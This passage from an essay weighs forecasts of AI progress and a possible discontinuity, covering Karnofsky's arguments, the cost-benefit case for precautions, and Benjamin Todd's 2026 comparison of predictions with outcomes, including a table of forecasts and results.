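No comparison is neutral, so a careful forecaster would give results for several. Karnofsky argues that some people will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusts any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. He adds that overwhelming evidence may not exist when people need it. This is a fair objection to dismissing all such forecasts because they sound alike. It has less force against starting with a low probability, which strong evidence can still overcome. Accepting such claims too easily would also mislead people in every other century.

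### Acting before the proof is in

A government can have good reason to prepare for a jump that it thinks is unlikely. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a tenth of the damage from an event that would otherwise cost $1 trillion. The precaution saves $100 billion if the event happens, so it is worth buying if the event's probability is above 1 per cent. Hanson accepted the equivalent point about profits when he described UberTool, an imaginary company with a plan to take over most industries. He wrote that even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor, but that the investor would still need some reason to believe in that chance.

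The result of the calculation depends on the precaution. Requiring AI companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, as Ord suggests, would be a small burden. Other responses do serious harm if the forecast is wrong. Thorstad says that belief in the singularity helped move charitable money away from global health and towards preventing disasters caused by AI. Fisher and Severini warn that companies and states that consider the technology inevitable will race to build it first, which could help make the forecast come true. The need for caution can therefore justify measures with small burdens on weak evidence, but not every measure, and it does not make the event any more likely.

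Many other people say their cause has enormous stakes, and Karnofsky accepts that most of them must be wrong. A government that acted on every small chance of a huge loss would soon run out of money, so it has to compare the evidence for each one.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scores a range of predictions, including his own, against 18 months of AI progress. He finds that the public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who allowed six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have done fairly well.

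| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80 per cent reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
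| AI solves an open problem in mathematics like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026, awaiting formal validation |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect by now (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Todd's first two forecasts were higher than most. He reports that in September AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous unsolved mathematical questions, though formal validation could take several years. He had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027. If the solution holds up, the median estimate of the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 was about 28 years too late. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

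By contrast, four of the five prominent predictions that AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled by August were too fast, including one that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bold, and five is a tiny sample. A much older forecast was also too fast. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had begun by extrapolating the growth of coal production, expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

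Todd's results are strong evidence against the expectation that AI would soon slow down, and against treating a slow forecast as the safe choice. A critic who asks for strong evidence of fast progress should ask for equally strong evidence that it will stop. The results also suggest that if AI has a threshold, it may come sooner than most forecasters thought.

Surprises are much weaker evidence of a discontinuity, because a change can follow the earlier trend and still surprise people who expected something else. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, that would have meant expecting about 10 points a year instead of the 14 that followed. After 18 months the forecast would have been six points too low, even though the trend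 had not changed.

Todd's second mistake was in how he read test scores. On the kind of curve that AI progress tends to follow, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20, so a lot of progress can occur while scores are still low. FrontierMath scores rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent nine months later. If the odds of solving a problem double with every 1.8 points on Epoch's index, that rise required about eight points, or seven months of ordinary progress, so it also needs no special explanation.

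Forecasters who expected a slowdown would have been wrong whether progress jumped or merely continued, so their error does little to distinguish the two. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. But the sharpest acceleration in the scenario comes in 2027, after AI has taken over most of the research, so its accuracy so far also leaves the question open.
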